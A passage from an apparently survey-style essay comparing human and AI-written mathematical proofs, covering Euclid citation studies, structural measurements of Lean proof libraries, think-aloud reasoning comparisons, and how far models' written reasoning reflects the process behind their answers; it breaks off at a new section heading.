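The AI proof starts from Euclid's Definition 5.5, under which a : b = c : d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma compares with nb in the same way as mc does with nd (both greater, both equal or both less). A direct proof therefore has to compare m(a + b) with nb, and m(c + d) with nd.

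If n is no larger than m, the first magnitude in each pair is greater, because mb alone is at least as large as nb, and md as nd. If n is larger than m, we subtract mb from both magnitudes in the first pair and md from both in the second. This leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b, and mc to compare with (n − m)d. Because a : b = c : d, both comparisons have the same result, which completes the proof.

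People had found this direct route long before. Robert Simson, who edited Euclid in the eighteenth century, objected that the traditional proof assumes that a suitable magnitude g exists. His own proof uses Definition 5.5 with Propositions 5.5 and 5.6. Another critic, Austin, gave a shorter proof from Propositions 5.12 and 5.16, but it works only if all four magnitudes are of the same kind.

Any two of these three human proofs also have a Jaccard similarity of zero, so the AI proof's score of zero against Heath's can't serve as evidence of an AI style. This one proposition doesn't show how much human proofs vary across the other 464, especially as Simson and Austin were looking for alternative proofs.

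### Whether the difference is a style

Two runs of one model should agree, because the same network is working on the same problem with the same instructions. The agreement of 0.68 is like that between two proofs written by one person on different days, and it shows that Opus has stable habits. The classifications were also stable. Before Opus corrected its errors, 69% of propositions fell into the same class in all three runs, compared with about 32% if the classes had been assigned at random in the same proportions.

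The agreement between different models is better evidence for a shared AI style, though all three worked from the same kind of prompt. All three followed Heath's line of argument in most proofs, but the number of propositions they proved in their own way ranged from 34 for Fable to 161 for GPT-6 Astra. Their clearest similarity is that they cite many foundations.

That habit may largely reflect how the citations were recorded. Li and colleagues told the models to list every element they used. Heath's references are brief notes in brackets. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (2008) explains that they refer back to earlier propositions, postulates and common notions. They do not list everything a step depends on. They also may not be Euclid's choices, since Wolfram reports in *Empirical metamathematics* that editors apparently added such notes only in the past few centuries.

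The record also has mistakes and omissions. When Mao and colleagues translated the first three books into Lean, following the text step by step, they found at least 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the English text they used. Proofs in the later books may cite no foundations. The proof of Proposition 12.18 cites only four earlier propositions, although it also depends on the meaning of words such as "sphere".

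A simple check would be to give Heath's own proofs to several people, or to the models, and ask them to list everything the proofs use, following the same rule. If the share of foundations in Heath's proofs rose from 13% to nearly 40%, most of the apparent difference in style would come from how results are cited rather than how they are proved. If it stayed near 13%, Li and colleagues' claim would be much stronger.

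The study also needs a within-human spread, because it compares the models with a single human text. For a fair control, researchers could:

1. Recruit people who know geometry well but have not recently studied the *Elements*.
2. Choose propositions of varying difficulty, and give people the same statements, lists of earlier results and instructions as the models.
3. Ask each person to prove some of the propositions again several weeks later, to measure how consistent individuals are.
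4. Compare people with one another, people with models, and models with one another, both for all citations and for theorems alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people's citations for the same proposition have a similarity between 0.35 and 0.50, while one person's two attempts average 0.70. Opus, at 0.68 with itself, would then be about as consistent as a person. If the similarity between a person and a model averaged 0.40, the models would fall within the human range. If instead pairs of people averaged 0.65 and a person and a model only 0.35, the models would have a distinct way of citing.

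### Why human and machine proofs can still have the same structure

An earlier study, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020), seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compared 48 proofs written in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, with four human texts: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DeDeo told Quanta Magazine that "computer proofs may not be as alien as we think".

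To study how people can trust long proofs, Viteri and DeDeo turned each proof into a network linking every claim to the claims it depends on. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a simple chain of more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. A network is more robust because several lines of argument can support the same claim.

Both the human and the Coq networks consisted of modules, groups of claims with many links to one another and fewer to the rest. This lets a reader become confident in one part of a proof before settling the others. Both also had a few claims that the proof used over and over, and many that it used only once or twice. The probability that a claim has d uses was roughly proportional to

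d<sup>−α</sup>.

If α is 2, claims with twice as many uses are about a quarter as common. The average α was 2.15 for the Coq proofs. It was 1.97 for Euclid, 2.28 for Apollonius, 2.44 for Spinoza and 3.39 for Wiles, though the Wiles figure is uncertain because the network was small.

This result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues because Jaccard similarity depends on which results a proof cites, while α depends only on how unevenly the citations are spread. Suppose one author uses theorem A fifty times and theorem B five times, and another author does the reverse. Their networks can have the same value of α even if the two authors never cite the same theorem when proving the same proposition. Li and colleagues found that the models' networks kept the same general pattern as Heath's, but with more citations.

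The two studies also tested different kinds of machine proof. Mathematicians wrote the Coq proofs and software filled in gaps, so people probably chose most of the main ideas. Li and colleagues had language models write whole proofs by themselves. The Coq results therefore can't show that proofs by today's AI systems are human-like.

A similar α is also weak evidence of similar thinking. Viteri and DeDeo point out that the same pattern appears in cultural and biological systems that grow by reusing existing parts. The Coq average is within the range of the human texts, between Euclid and Apollonius, but four texts are a small sample, and a philosophical work isn't far outside the range of the mathematical proofs.

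Viteri and DeDeo explain Wiles's unusual value by noting that he wrote for specialists and did not mention common axioms and lemmas every time he relied on them, so his network has fewer heavily used claims. Heath's references similarly leave out definitions and common notions. Some of what Li and colleagues describe as an AI habit of citing foundations may therefore reflect what human writers leave out.

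## Comparing the structure of formal proofs

Li and colleagues compared citations in Euclid's *Elements*, but their figures for the human proofs depended on which results an editor had chosen to note. Lean proofs avoid this problem because a complete formal proof contains every result it relies on, whoever wrote it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) uses this completeness to measure how much the structure of AI-written proofs differs from that of human ones.

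OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics contains 524 projects and 26 million lines of Lean. Aryal analyzed a random sample of 96 projects with about 36,000 theorems, which was about as much as a MacBook Air could handle. The main human baseline was mathlib. The second was research code that people wrote to prove particular results in two projects, one on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series and the other on turning a sphere inside out.

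Aryal also measured three smaller collections of AI proofs: a sphere-packing proof by Math Inc's Gauss system; AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam, a university competition; and Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

### Proof terms and intermediate claims

A proof term is the complete object that Lean builds from tactics and that the kernel checks. Aryal uses a small theorem as an example: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The Lean proof has two lines:

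1. State that a ≤ c, which follows from the two assumptions, and name this fact h₃.
2. Conclude from h₃ that a ≤ c + 1, because any number that is at most c is also at most c + 1.

The first line is an intermediate claim. It isn't necessary, because the author could replace h₃ in the second line with its proof. Doing this for every intermediate claim gives the proof's claim-free form, which proves the same theorem by the same idea.

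A short text can produce a large proof term. The tactic omega, which solves whole-number arithmetic problems, is called with one word but writes a full proof of its answer into the term. Aryal calls this proof a certificate.

### The wording of the code

Aryal first compared the text of the files. A simple language model, trained on mathlib, predicted each token from the previous four. Held-out mathlib files averaged 5.15 bits of surprisal per token, and OpenAI's files averaged 7.00. OpenAI's typical project had higher surprisal than mathlib's in all 17 areas of mathematics that Aryal could compare, so differences in subject don't explain the gap.

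But 76% of the gap came from the names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions. Human research code averaged 6.67 bits, much closer to OpenAI's figure than to mathlib's. Two parts of that code, which people had written to add to mathlib, averaged 5.15 bits, the same as mathlib. So the model mostly measures whether authors follow mathlib's conventions, and people seem to follow them when they plan to contribute.

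In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) reached the same conclusion with other code. By a similar measure, CSLib, a human-written library of computer science, was further from mathlib than any of the four AI-written libraries they tested. A detector based on this kind of surprisal would have mistaken CSLib for the AI-written library.

### The mix of proof steps

Proof terms allow a comparison that ignores names. Aryal removed from each step everything specific to its theorem, keeping only the general form of the statements and how often the proof uses each hypothesis (never, once or more than once). Every use of the rule "if x = y and y = z, then x = z" therefore counts as the same kind of step, whatever x, y and z are. A project's mix of steps is the share that each of the 300 most common kinds takes up.

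Aryal fitted a normal distribution to the mixes in each collection and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much two distributions differ. OpenAI's projects were 280 bits from mathlib's. Random sets of 96 mathlib projects were typically 49 bits from the rest of mathlib, and at most 58 in ten draws, so OpenAI's projects were 5.8 times as far from mathlib as a typical random sample was.

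About a third of the distance came from the tools. Certificates made up 32% of the steps in OpenAI's proofs and 9% in mathlib's. When Aryal collapsed each certificate into a single step, the distance fell to 182 bits, or 3.7 times the figure for random samples. Two stricter versions, which also collapsed or removed the steps that Lean's rewriting tactics leave behind, gave ratios of 3.4 and 3.9.

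The human research code was 1.8 times as far from mathlib as random mathlib samples of the same size. With certificates collapsed, the ratio fell to 1.1, which is no more than chance would produce. This is the study's best evidence that OpenAI's proofs differ from human proofs in general, not only from mathlib. The evidence is weaker than the ratios suggest because there were only 11 human research projects. Smaller random samples of mathlib lie further from the rest by chance, so the same distance gives a lower ratio when the sample is small.

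The comparison with random samples also exaggerates how unusual OpenAI's projects are. As in the comparison of human Go games with GNU Go's, each random sample mixes many people, whose differences largely cancel out. Subject matter could also explain some of the difference. After Aryal removed the traces of the tools, chains of lemmas about inequalities contributed most to the remaining difference. OpenAI's projects may deal with inequalities more often.

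The second human baseline, research code, changes the interpretation of individual habits. The habit of putting the goal into a standard form and then finishing the proof at once was unusually strong in 13.5% of OpenAI's theorems and 12.8% of those in human research code, but only 0.9% of mathlib's. A comparison with mathlib alone would therefore make it look like a sign of AI. By contrast, the habit of calling an arithmetic tactic in the middle of a chain of equations was strong in 6.3% of OpenAI's theorems and in less than 1% of those in either human collection.

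### When an intermediate claim saves space

Aryal's third measurement compares each proof with its own claim-free form, so it doesn't depend on mathlib's conventions. Suppose the proof of a claim has p steps and the author uses the claim u times. Without the claim, the author has to repeat its proof each time, which takes u × p steps. With it, the author needs p steps for one copy, u steps to refer to it and one step to name it. Naming the claim therefore saves space if

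(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

A 10-step argument used three times takes 30 steps without a name and 14 with one. A 3-step argument used twice takes 6 steps with or without a name. Naming a claim that is used only once always adds two steps, as with h₃ in the small example.

Aryal applied this to proofs of at least 10 steps.

| Collection | Proofs | With an intermediate claim | Larger with their claims than without |
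|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 143,448 | 17% | 13% |
| Human research code | 3,195 | 33% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 25,928 | 47% | 40% |
| Gauss (sphere packing) | 3,553 | 54% | 50% |
| AxiomProver (Putnam) | 353 | 73% | 67% |
| Aristotle (IMO) | 29 | 69% | 55% |

Aryal writes that many of the claims in OpenAI's proofs do no work. If "work" means saving space, the same is true of most claims in human proofs. Among proofs that contain claims, the claims make the proof larger in about 76% of cases in mathlib, 79% in human research code and 85% in OpenAI's library. OpenAI's proofs differ from human proofs mainly because far more of them contain claims.

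About three quarters of the claims in mathlib are used only once. Stating such a claim can make an argument easier to read, as "first we show that a ≤ c" does in prose, so a proof is not necessarily worse when its claims make it larger.

The difference in habits is still large. Aryal calculated how many bits each proof loses through claims that take more bits to state than they save. A random OpenAI project loses more than a random mathlib project 95% of the time, and more than a random project of human research code 85% of the time. Leaving out every proof that calls automation hardly changes the comparison with mathlib.

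### Realized compression

An author who repeats an argument without naming it also misses a chance to shorten the proof. To measure this, Aryal removed all the claims from each proof, looked for identical pieces of argument, and calculated how short the proof would be if the author had named every piece worth naming. The realized compression is the share of this possible saving that the author's own claims achieve.

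Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof's claim-free form has 800 steps. The author's useful claims reduce it to 400 steps, a compression of log₂(800 / 400), or 1 bit. Naming every repeated piece worth naming would reduce it to 200 steps, or 2 bits, so the author has achieved half of the available compression. For a whole collection, Aryal adds up the achieved bits and the available bits over all proofs, then divides the first total by the second.

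| Collection | All proofs | Proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research code | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |
| Gauss (sphere packing) | 14% | 33% |

The second column is the fairer comparison because certificates often contain repetition, and no author can name a piece inside one. This affects human proofs too. In one mathlib proof, about the determinant of a matrix called E₈, a better layout would reduce 561,653 steps to 21,052, but a tactic had produced the repetition. Among proofs without automation, human research code is no longer distinguishable from mathlib, while OpenAI's projects still realize less than either.

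These are shares of a small quantity. The average OpenAI proof has 0.115 bits of compression available and realizes 0.035. Realizing the other 0.08 bits through better naming would shorten the proof by only about 5%, and the corresponding figure for mathlib is less than 1%. The collections also overlap. Among proofs without automation, a random OpenAI project realizes more than a random mathlib project 36% of the time. Realized compression can therefore distinguish large collections, but it would often misclassify a single project.

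Claims can in principle shorten proofs far more than this. If each claim in a chain uses the previous one twice, removing ten of them produces 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, copies of the first argument. Some mathlib proofs have hundreds of nested claims, and their claim-free forms are 2<sup>300</sup> to 2<sup>450</sup> times as large as the proofs people wrote. Aryal calculated these sizes by storing each distinct piece once and counting its copies, without writing the proofs out. Such proofs are rare, and sharing could halve the size of at most 2.3% of the proofs in any collection.

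The low figure for sphere packing matches what people found when they worked on the code. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss often repeated local patterns where a person would have separated out a reusable lemma. Gauss expanded the project from 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days, and a cleanup then reduced it to 60,000. Yet of all the AI collections, this one had the mix of steps closest to that of human code. This may be because people had written the Lean code and detailed plan that Gauss worked from.

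### Whether compression is a human trait

In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that the mathematics people discover and value is a tiny part of all valid deductions, and that it stands out by how well it compresses through layers of definitions, lemmas and theorems. They calculated that one result in mathlib would take about 10<sup>104</sup> basic symbols to write out in full. If they are right about compression, realized compression measures a distinguishing feature of human mathematics.

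Aryal's measure captures little of this, because it counts only identical repetitions within a single proof, while a mathematician's lemma usually covers several different cases. Aryal also tried treating each project's separate lemmas as claims. At this level, OpenAI's library seemed to compress more than mathlib with the first 67 OpenAI projects, but the difference was no longer statistically significant with 94.

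Other evidence on whole libraries is mixed. Asher and Pellegrino adapted a measure from Aksenov and colleagues, and it varied as much between different areas of mathlib as between human and AI libraries. They also measured the share of each library's text that is in definitions and theorems the library uses exactly once. This share was 31% to 43% in the human libraries, and 37%, 42%, 51% and 61% in the four AI libraries. So AI systems often leave repetition within a proof, but it isn't clear that they are generally worse at building on earlier results.

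### Differences that did not survive the controls

Length is a poor sign of AI authorship. OpenAI's proofs had a median of 27 steps per theorem, compared with 18.5 in mathlib, but human research code had a median of 29. Aryal attributes most of the extra length over mathlib to automation, which 21% of OpenAI's proofs call but only 4% of mathlib's. In random pairs of projects, OpenAI's proofs were longer 87% of the time overall and still longer 73% of the time among proofs that call no automation.

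Unused hypotheses were also more common in OpenAI's proofs, at 12% compared with 8% in mathlib. Controlling for automation did not remove this difference, but the rate in human research code, the second human baseline, was higher still, at 14%. People apparently also leave hypotheses unused when they are trying to reach one particular result.

### Problems with mathlib as a baseline

Aryal lists five features of mathlib that can make an AI proof look different for reasons unrelated to AI.

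Other contributors review each proof submitted to mathlib and may ask for changes before accepting it. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) collected 218 definitions and theorems that had changed substantially in review. In one case, the author had rebuilt a result that mathlib already contained, and the accepted version replaced the argument with a single line. Six language models scored the first and accepted versions separately and gave the accepted one the higher score in 64% to 81% of cases. Mathlib therefore shows how people write after editing, so the first versions would be a better baseline for unedited AI proofs.

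**Purpose.** Mathlib is a reference library, so its contributors state results in a general form for others to use, whereas OpenAI's projects each aim at particular results. Asher and Pellegrino found that purpose matters a great deal. The mathlib community's collection of one-off proofs had 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 in mathlib.

**Software version.** All the proofs had to work with the same version of mathlib, and some older ones no longer did. Aryal lost 67% of the theorems from the IMO, 20% from sphere packing, 11% from the Putnam and about 5% from the Carleson project. Long proofs are more likely to break, so the remaining proofs are shorter on average than the original set.

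Tools add certificates, and they also change over time. Mathlib recently replaced the omega tactic with a newer one that does the same job, while OpenAI's code still uses omega. Counting the two tactics as different would have raised the distance between the collections from 280 to 316 bits.

Aryal controlled for mathematical subject when comparing texts but not when comparing steps. Asher and Pellegrino report that even within mathlib, some areas have 17 times as many intermediate claims per theorem as others.

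The human research code helps account for purpose and house style, but it is a very small sample, with 11 projects compared with 1,193 in mathlib. Those 11 projects come from only two efforts, which aren't fully independent because Floris van Doorn contributed to both.

### What separates whole libraries

Asher and Pellegrino compared mathlib with two other human-written libraries and four AI-written ones. They counted a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it. Besides intermediate claims, they measured how authors make results available to others. An "instance" makes Lean apply general results to a particular structure automatically. A "private" definition or theorem can't be used in other files.

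| Library | Written by | Claims per theorem | Instances | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | people | 0.21 | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| mathlib community's one-off proofs | people | 0.89 | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| CSLib | people | 0.31 | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | people | 0.64 | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 2.7% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 3.2% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 0.8% | 18.7% |
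| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 1.2% | 37.1% |

The share of private results separates people from AI. The highest share for any area of mathlib is 6.9%, half the lowest figure for any AI library. The number of claims does not separate them, because the one-off human proofs have as many claims as Tau Ceti and more than FormalFrontier. This supports the suspicion that part of Aryal's result on claims reflects the purpose of the code.

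That difference is clear, but it is weak evidence about mathematical reasoning. Marking a theorem as private is a decision about who may use it, and a sentence in an AI system's instructions might change that decision. Human review could also explain the difference, since reviewers who want reusable code would object to hiding a seventh or more of it.

### Differences between AI systems and after feedback

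AI systems also differ widely from one another. In *LeanPolish*, Bourigault (2026) ran the same automatic proof-shortening program on several collections of proofs. The program deletes unused material and replaces some steps with shorter tactics, and Lean checks every change. One pass removed 0.27% of the tokens in a sample of mathlib, 0.3% to 0.5% in Aristotle's IMO proofs, 1.3% in AxiomProver's Putnam proofs and 19.7% in a set of competition proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2. By this measure, Aristotle is much closer to mathlib than to Goedel-Prover-V2.

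This is compatible with Aryal's finding that 67% of AxiomProver's proofs are larger with their claims than without, because the shortening program keeps any claim that the proof uses at least once, while Aryal counts a claim used only once as a waste of space. Both are reasonable measures of redundancy, but they can rank the same code very differently.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProofOptimizer* that many provers are rewarded only for correct proofs, so their training does little to encourage brevity. They trained a model to shorten proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2, and it cut their length by an average of 87% on one set of competition problems and 57% on a harder one. One proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76. Much of the original length was unnecessary, and the same may be true of the Riemann proof's 17 million lines. A shorter text doesn't always mean a smaller proof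 term, though, because one tactic call can replace many written steps and insert a large certificate.

Feedback can change some habits without changing others. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had Claude Code translate a textbook proof of a geometry theorem into about 5,000 lines of Lean. One of them, a Lean expert, reviewed the code and complained of "long walls of have statements" (the "have" tactic introduces an intermediate claim). After AI agents revised the code in response, it had fewer such walls and more separate lemmas.

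The definitions hardly improved, and the reviewer judged 61 of the 62 poor. One just gave a new name to the statement that n is less than the dimension of a space. This is a single project, and the reviewer knew that AI had written it. Still, it suggests that counting intermediate claims measures one of the easier habits to change. The choice of definitions may be a more lasting difference, and these counts miss it.

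### A procedure for comparing formal proofs

Together, these studies suggest how to compare two collections of formal proofs:

1. Choose a second human baseline with the same purpose as the AI code. For proofs of particular results, this means human research projects or one-off proofs, preferably from before the authors could have used AI.
2. Compile everything against the same version of the library, and record which proofs fail.
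3. Remove the tools' traces by collapsing each certificate into a single step, then repeat the analysis on proofs that call no automation.
4. Compare each proof with its own claim-free form, which removes the effect of naming conventions.
5. Test the measuring program on cases where logic fixes the answer. Aryal's first version broke a mathematical rule about removing claims in more than half of the mathlib proofs where the rule applied. This exposed two errors in the program, which Claude Code had written under Aryal's direction.

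The most useful addition would be a direct experiment in which researchers give the same prose proof to several experienced Lean users and several AI systems, then compare their code before anyone edits it. Everyone would have the same subject, purpose and main ideas, and the human versions would show how much people's formal proofs differ from one another.

### The sense of "alien" that these measurements capture

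The surprisal of the text mostly reflects names. The other measurements concern whether AI systems take routes that people don't, but only at the level of the small steps in a proof and how the author arranges them. At that level, OpenAI's proofs differ from the available human ones, most clearly in how often they state claims that save no space.

The structure of the code doesn't show whether a proof's main ideas are unusual. FormalFrontier, for example, translates mathematics from textbooks and research papers, so most of its ideas came from people, but its code still differs from the human libraries. OpenAI's library contains prose manuscripts as well as Lean code. If the model wrote the manuscripts first and then translated them, the code may reflect how it translates more than how it found the proofs.

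## What outputs reveal about the reasoning behind them

A proof's Lean code may reflect how a model translates proofs more than how it finds them, and other outputs have the same problem. An output supports a claim about the process behind it only if other processes would have been less likely to produce it. A forced recapture in chess, for example, is no evidence of how the player thinks, because any competent player would make it.

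### Turing's test and Block's lookup table

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test based only on behaviour. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that if a machine did well, there would be little point in asking whether it can think. The judge may ask about anything, and in Turing's sample conversation the judge sets a chess problem and an addition. The answer to the addition comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100, as a person's might be.

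A good imitation can come from a very different process. Turing replied to this objection that we can't observe other people's thoughts either, and we assume from their behavior that they think.

This is a good reply to the question of whether a machine thinks, but a weaker one to the question of whether it thinks as people do. We also know that other people have brains like ours and learned in similar ways, so similar behaviour probably has a similar cause. We don't have that evidence for AlphaZero or a language model. Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way very different from a person's. Maia, for example, usually passed for a person in the blind test, although it doesn't look ahead.

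In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme version of the objection. The number of sensible typed conversations that fit in an hour is finite. Block imagined programmers who write them all down, and a machine that finds a stored conversation matching the exchange so far and types its next line. The machine would pass Turing's test, but all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

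The strongest answer to Block is that nobody could build the table. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A program that plays well in almost any position must therefore work out its moves from something far more compact than a list. Block could accept this, because he needed the table only to show that behaviour doesn't define intelligence. Good play in a wide range of new positions still rules out pure lookup, but it is compatible with many compact processes, only some of which are human-like.

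Lookup is practical on a small scale. Chess programs can use complete tables to play endings with up to seven pieces without making mistakes or looking ahead. GPT-5 did something similar when it found published solutions to several Erdős problems. The argument against lookup therefore applies only to problems that are new to the system.

### Performance and competence

Different outputs can be as misleading as similar ones. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied a distinction from linguistics and child psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Babies apparently know that things fall, since they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a support, but their poor motor control makes them drop their toys as if they didn't know.

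Firestone proposed three rules for fair comparisons, each with an example from image recognition:

1. **Give the machine human limits.** Changes too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a simulated retina in front of the network, they needed larger changes to fool it, and people who saw the altered pictures briefly made the same mistake.
2. **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd, but they have to pick from a fixed list. People who had to choose from a few such labels agreed with the network more often than chance would produce.
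3. **Fit the task to each.** People's ability to recognize a cropped picture collapses suddenly when the crop gets slightly too small, and networks seemed to lack this sudden drop. But the researchers had selected the crops for people. With crops selected for the network, its accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

The first rule also applies to games. Firestone notes that experts have found some programs' video-game strategies "almost nonsensical", but that the programs could see the whole map at once and react faster than any person. If the programs had had human limits, they might have played more like people.

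This distinction could be used to excuse any failure, since there is always some limitation to blame, so Firestone proposes removing the suspected limitation and testing again. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some signs but not the grammar, which makes a real difference in competence much more likely. Similarly, a lack of search might have explained why KataGo misjudges circular groups, but it still chose losing moves after a billion simulations.

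Human performance needs to be assessed as carefully as AI performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

### Written reasoning and human solutions

Language models write down their reasoning, which provides evidence that Go programs don't. The simplest thing to measure is its length. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and others, who gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types, then timed the people and counted the models' tokens. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. For both, arithmetic was the least demanding type, and the most demanding was puzzles that require working out how one coloured grid turns into another.

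This similarity is real, but it is weak evidence of a shared process, because almost any solver needs more steps for harder problems. A mechanical adding machine that works digit by digit also takes longer to add longer numbers.

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalyzed the data. Across 400 grid puzzles, people's times correlated modestly with the length of a model's reasoning, at 0.16 to 0.30 for the five reasoning models with enough data. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people who solved it took about 27% longer than people who failed, while models produced longer reasoning on failed attempts than on successful ones.

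People who failed had often given up early. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts, people made a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models tended to keep writing, and their failed attempts contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful attempts of the same length. This fits Gowers's suggestion that training does little to teach models to avoid dead ends.

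The evidence has gaps, however. The data don't identify individual participants, so Wang couldn't check whether people who try harder both take longer and succeed more often. Each model contributed only one attempt per puzzle, so Wang was comparing different models rather than one model's successes with its own failures. The pattern also varied by task. In a test of relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed the two groups separately.

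*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares one human and one model solution to each of 4,895 competition problems, labelling every solution with strategies from a list of 30. The human solutions make more use of symmetry, invariants and extra lines drawn in a figure, while the model solutions rely more on algebra, equations and coordinates. The difference is largest in geometry and much smaller in algebra and number theory.

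Two proofs that a triangle with two equal sides has equal base angles illustrate the difference. A person might draw a line from the top to the middle of the base and compare the two halves. A solver using coordinates could put the corners at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, h). The two sides then have slopes h and −h, so they are equally steep and the base angles are equal.

Petrov and colleagues found a larger difference in number theory, where models often used obscure techniques that did not appear in the collected human solutions. In that subject, 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's solutions matched no human solution. The two results are compatible because a list of 30 broad strategies would put an obscure theorem and a familiar one under the same heading. Liang and colleagues also had only one human solution per problem, so they couldn't measure how much people differ, and many students also solve geometry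 problems with coordinates.

Liang and colleagues then gave two small models one strategy at a time as a hint and recorded how often they answered correctly. Hints about coordinates and case analysis often worked better when they came from model solutions, while hints about similar triangles and prime factorization worked better when they came from human solutions. The models rarely used the latter two strategies without hints. A model may therefore be able to carry out a human strategy that it seldom chooses, which is again the difference between competence and performance.

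### People thinking aloud

Finished solutions leave out false starts, so a better baseline for written reasoning is a recording of people thinking aloud as they work. Such recordings contain information about the reasoning process. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) compared explanations of people's decisions built from their choices alone with explanations built from both their choices and their spoken thoughts. The explanations that included spoken thoughts predicted behaviour better and described a different process.

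*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison with AI. It compares 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud on 30 problems with 450 pieces of written reasoning from 15 models on the same problems. None of the problems required special knowledge. In one, a friend is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer messages, and the solver has to work out what is wrong. A participant and a small model both blamed a mismatch in communication styles, the participant in 285 words and the model in 744.

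A language model, GPT-4.1, scored every text from 0 to 2 on 28 features of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from the goal. The scores were adjusted for length. Every feature in the human recordings also appeared in the models' reasoning, where 25 of the 28 were more common. People more often mentioned their own circumstances and the limits of their knowledge.

People and models differed most clearly when they got the answer wrong. People's score for logical coherence fell from 1.81 in correct attempts to 1.02 in incorrect ones, while the models' score fell by only 0.18, from 1.94. A listener could often hear that a person's reasoning was failing, but someone reading a model's text would have had much less warning. The models did much less checking in their failed attempts, so missing checks may be a better warning sign than muddled logic.

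Speech is messier than writing, and a language model may give high marks to fluent text. These could explain the models' high scores for coherence, but it is less clear that either explains why coherence fell so much more in people's failed attempts than in the models'. The participants were also ordinary volunteers solving everyday problems, so the study can't show how a mathematician's thinking compares with that of a model proving a research theorem.

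Asking models to imitate people doesn't remove the difference. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had models continue the spoken thoughts of real students, and the continuations were too coherent, too wordy and too confident.

To compare models with people fairly, researchers also need to know how much people's thinking varies. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 (for example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4). Software turned each recording into a graph of the combinations the player tried, and its results agreed moderately well with those of human coders. Researchers could make the same graphs from models' written reasoning, then test whether a model's search differs from a person's more than people's searches differ from one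 another.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Terence Tao has described how the models work as a "stream of consciousness". In June 2026, Mint reported his view that they go by what should come next and sound more like "improv dialogue rather than scripted text", whereas people usually plan before a hard calculation. The study by Li, Kargupta and colleagues gives this some support. Models most often began by working towards an answer, while successful attempts tended to start by picking out the important features of the problem.

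Tao's description fits the text well, but the text may not show everything the model is doing. Although a model writes one token at a time, its network could be preparing for a later step before the text shows any sign of it. Mathematicians' rough notes, which also wander, are a fairer comparison for the model's text than a planned proof.

Another reason for caution is that models learned from people how to write about reasoning. People write phrases such as "wait, that can't be right" when they notice a mistake. A model might do so for the same reason, or because such phrases often appear at that point in human text. Some of the resemblance to people is also deliberate, as with DeepSeek-R1.

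Readers may also be looking at an edited version, as with OpenAI's summary of its model's reasoning on the unit distance problem.

The most serious problem is that written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. De Varda told MIT News that a model's written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. He thinks the computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the network, not in words. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. People's accounts of their own reasoning are incomplete too, because people tend not to mention steps they have practised many times.

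Written reasoning can still be useful if researchers test whether the answer depends on it by changing one step and letting the model continue. Suppose a model writes 7 × 8 = 56 and later adds 10 to get 66. If the researchers change 56 to 54 and the model answers 64, it was using the written step. If it still answers 66 without mentioning the error, something else produced the answer.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

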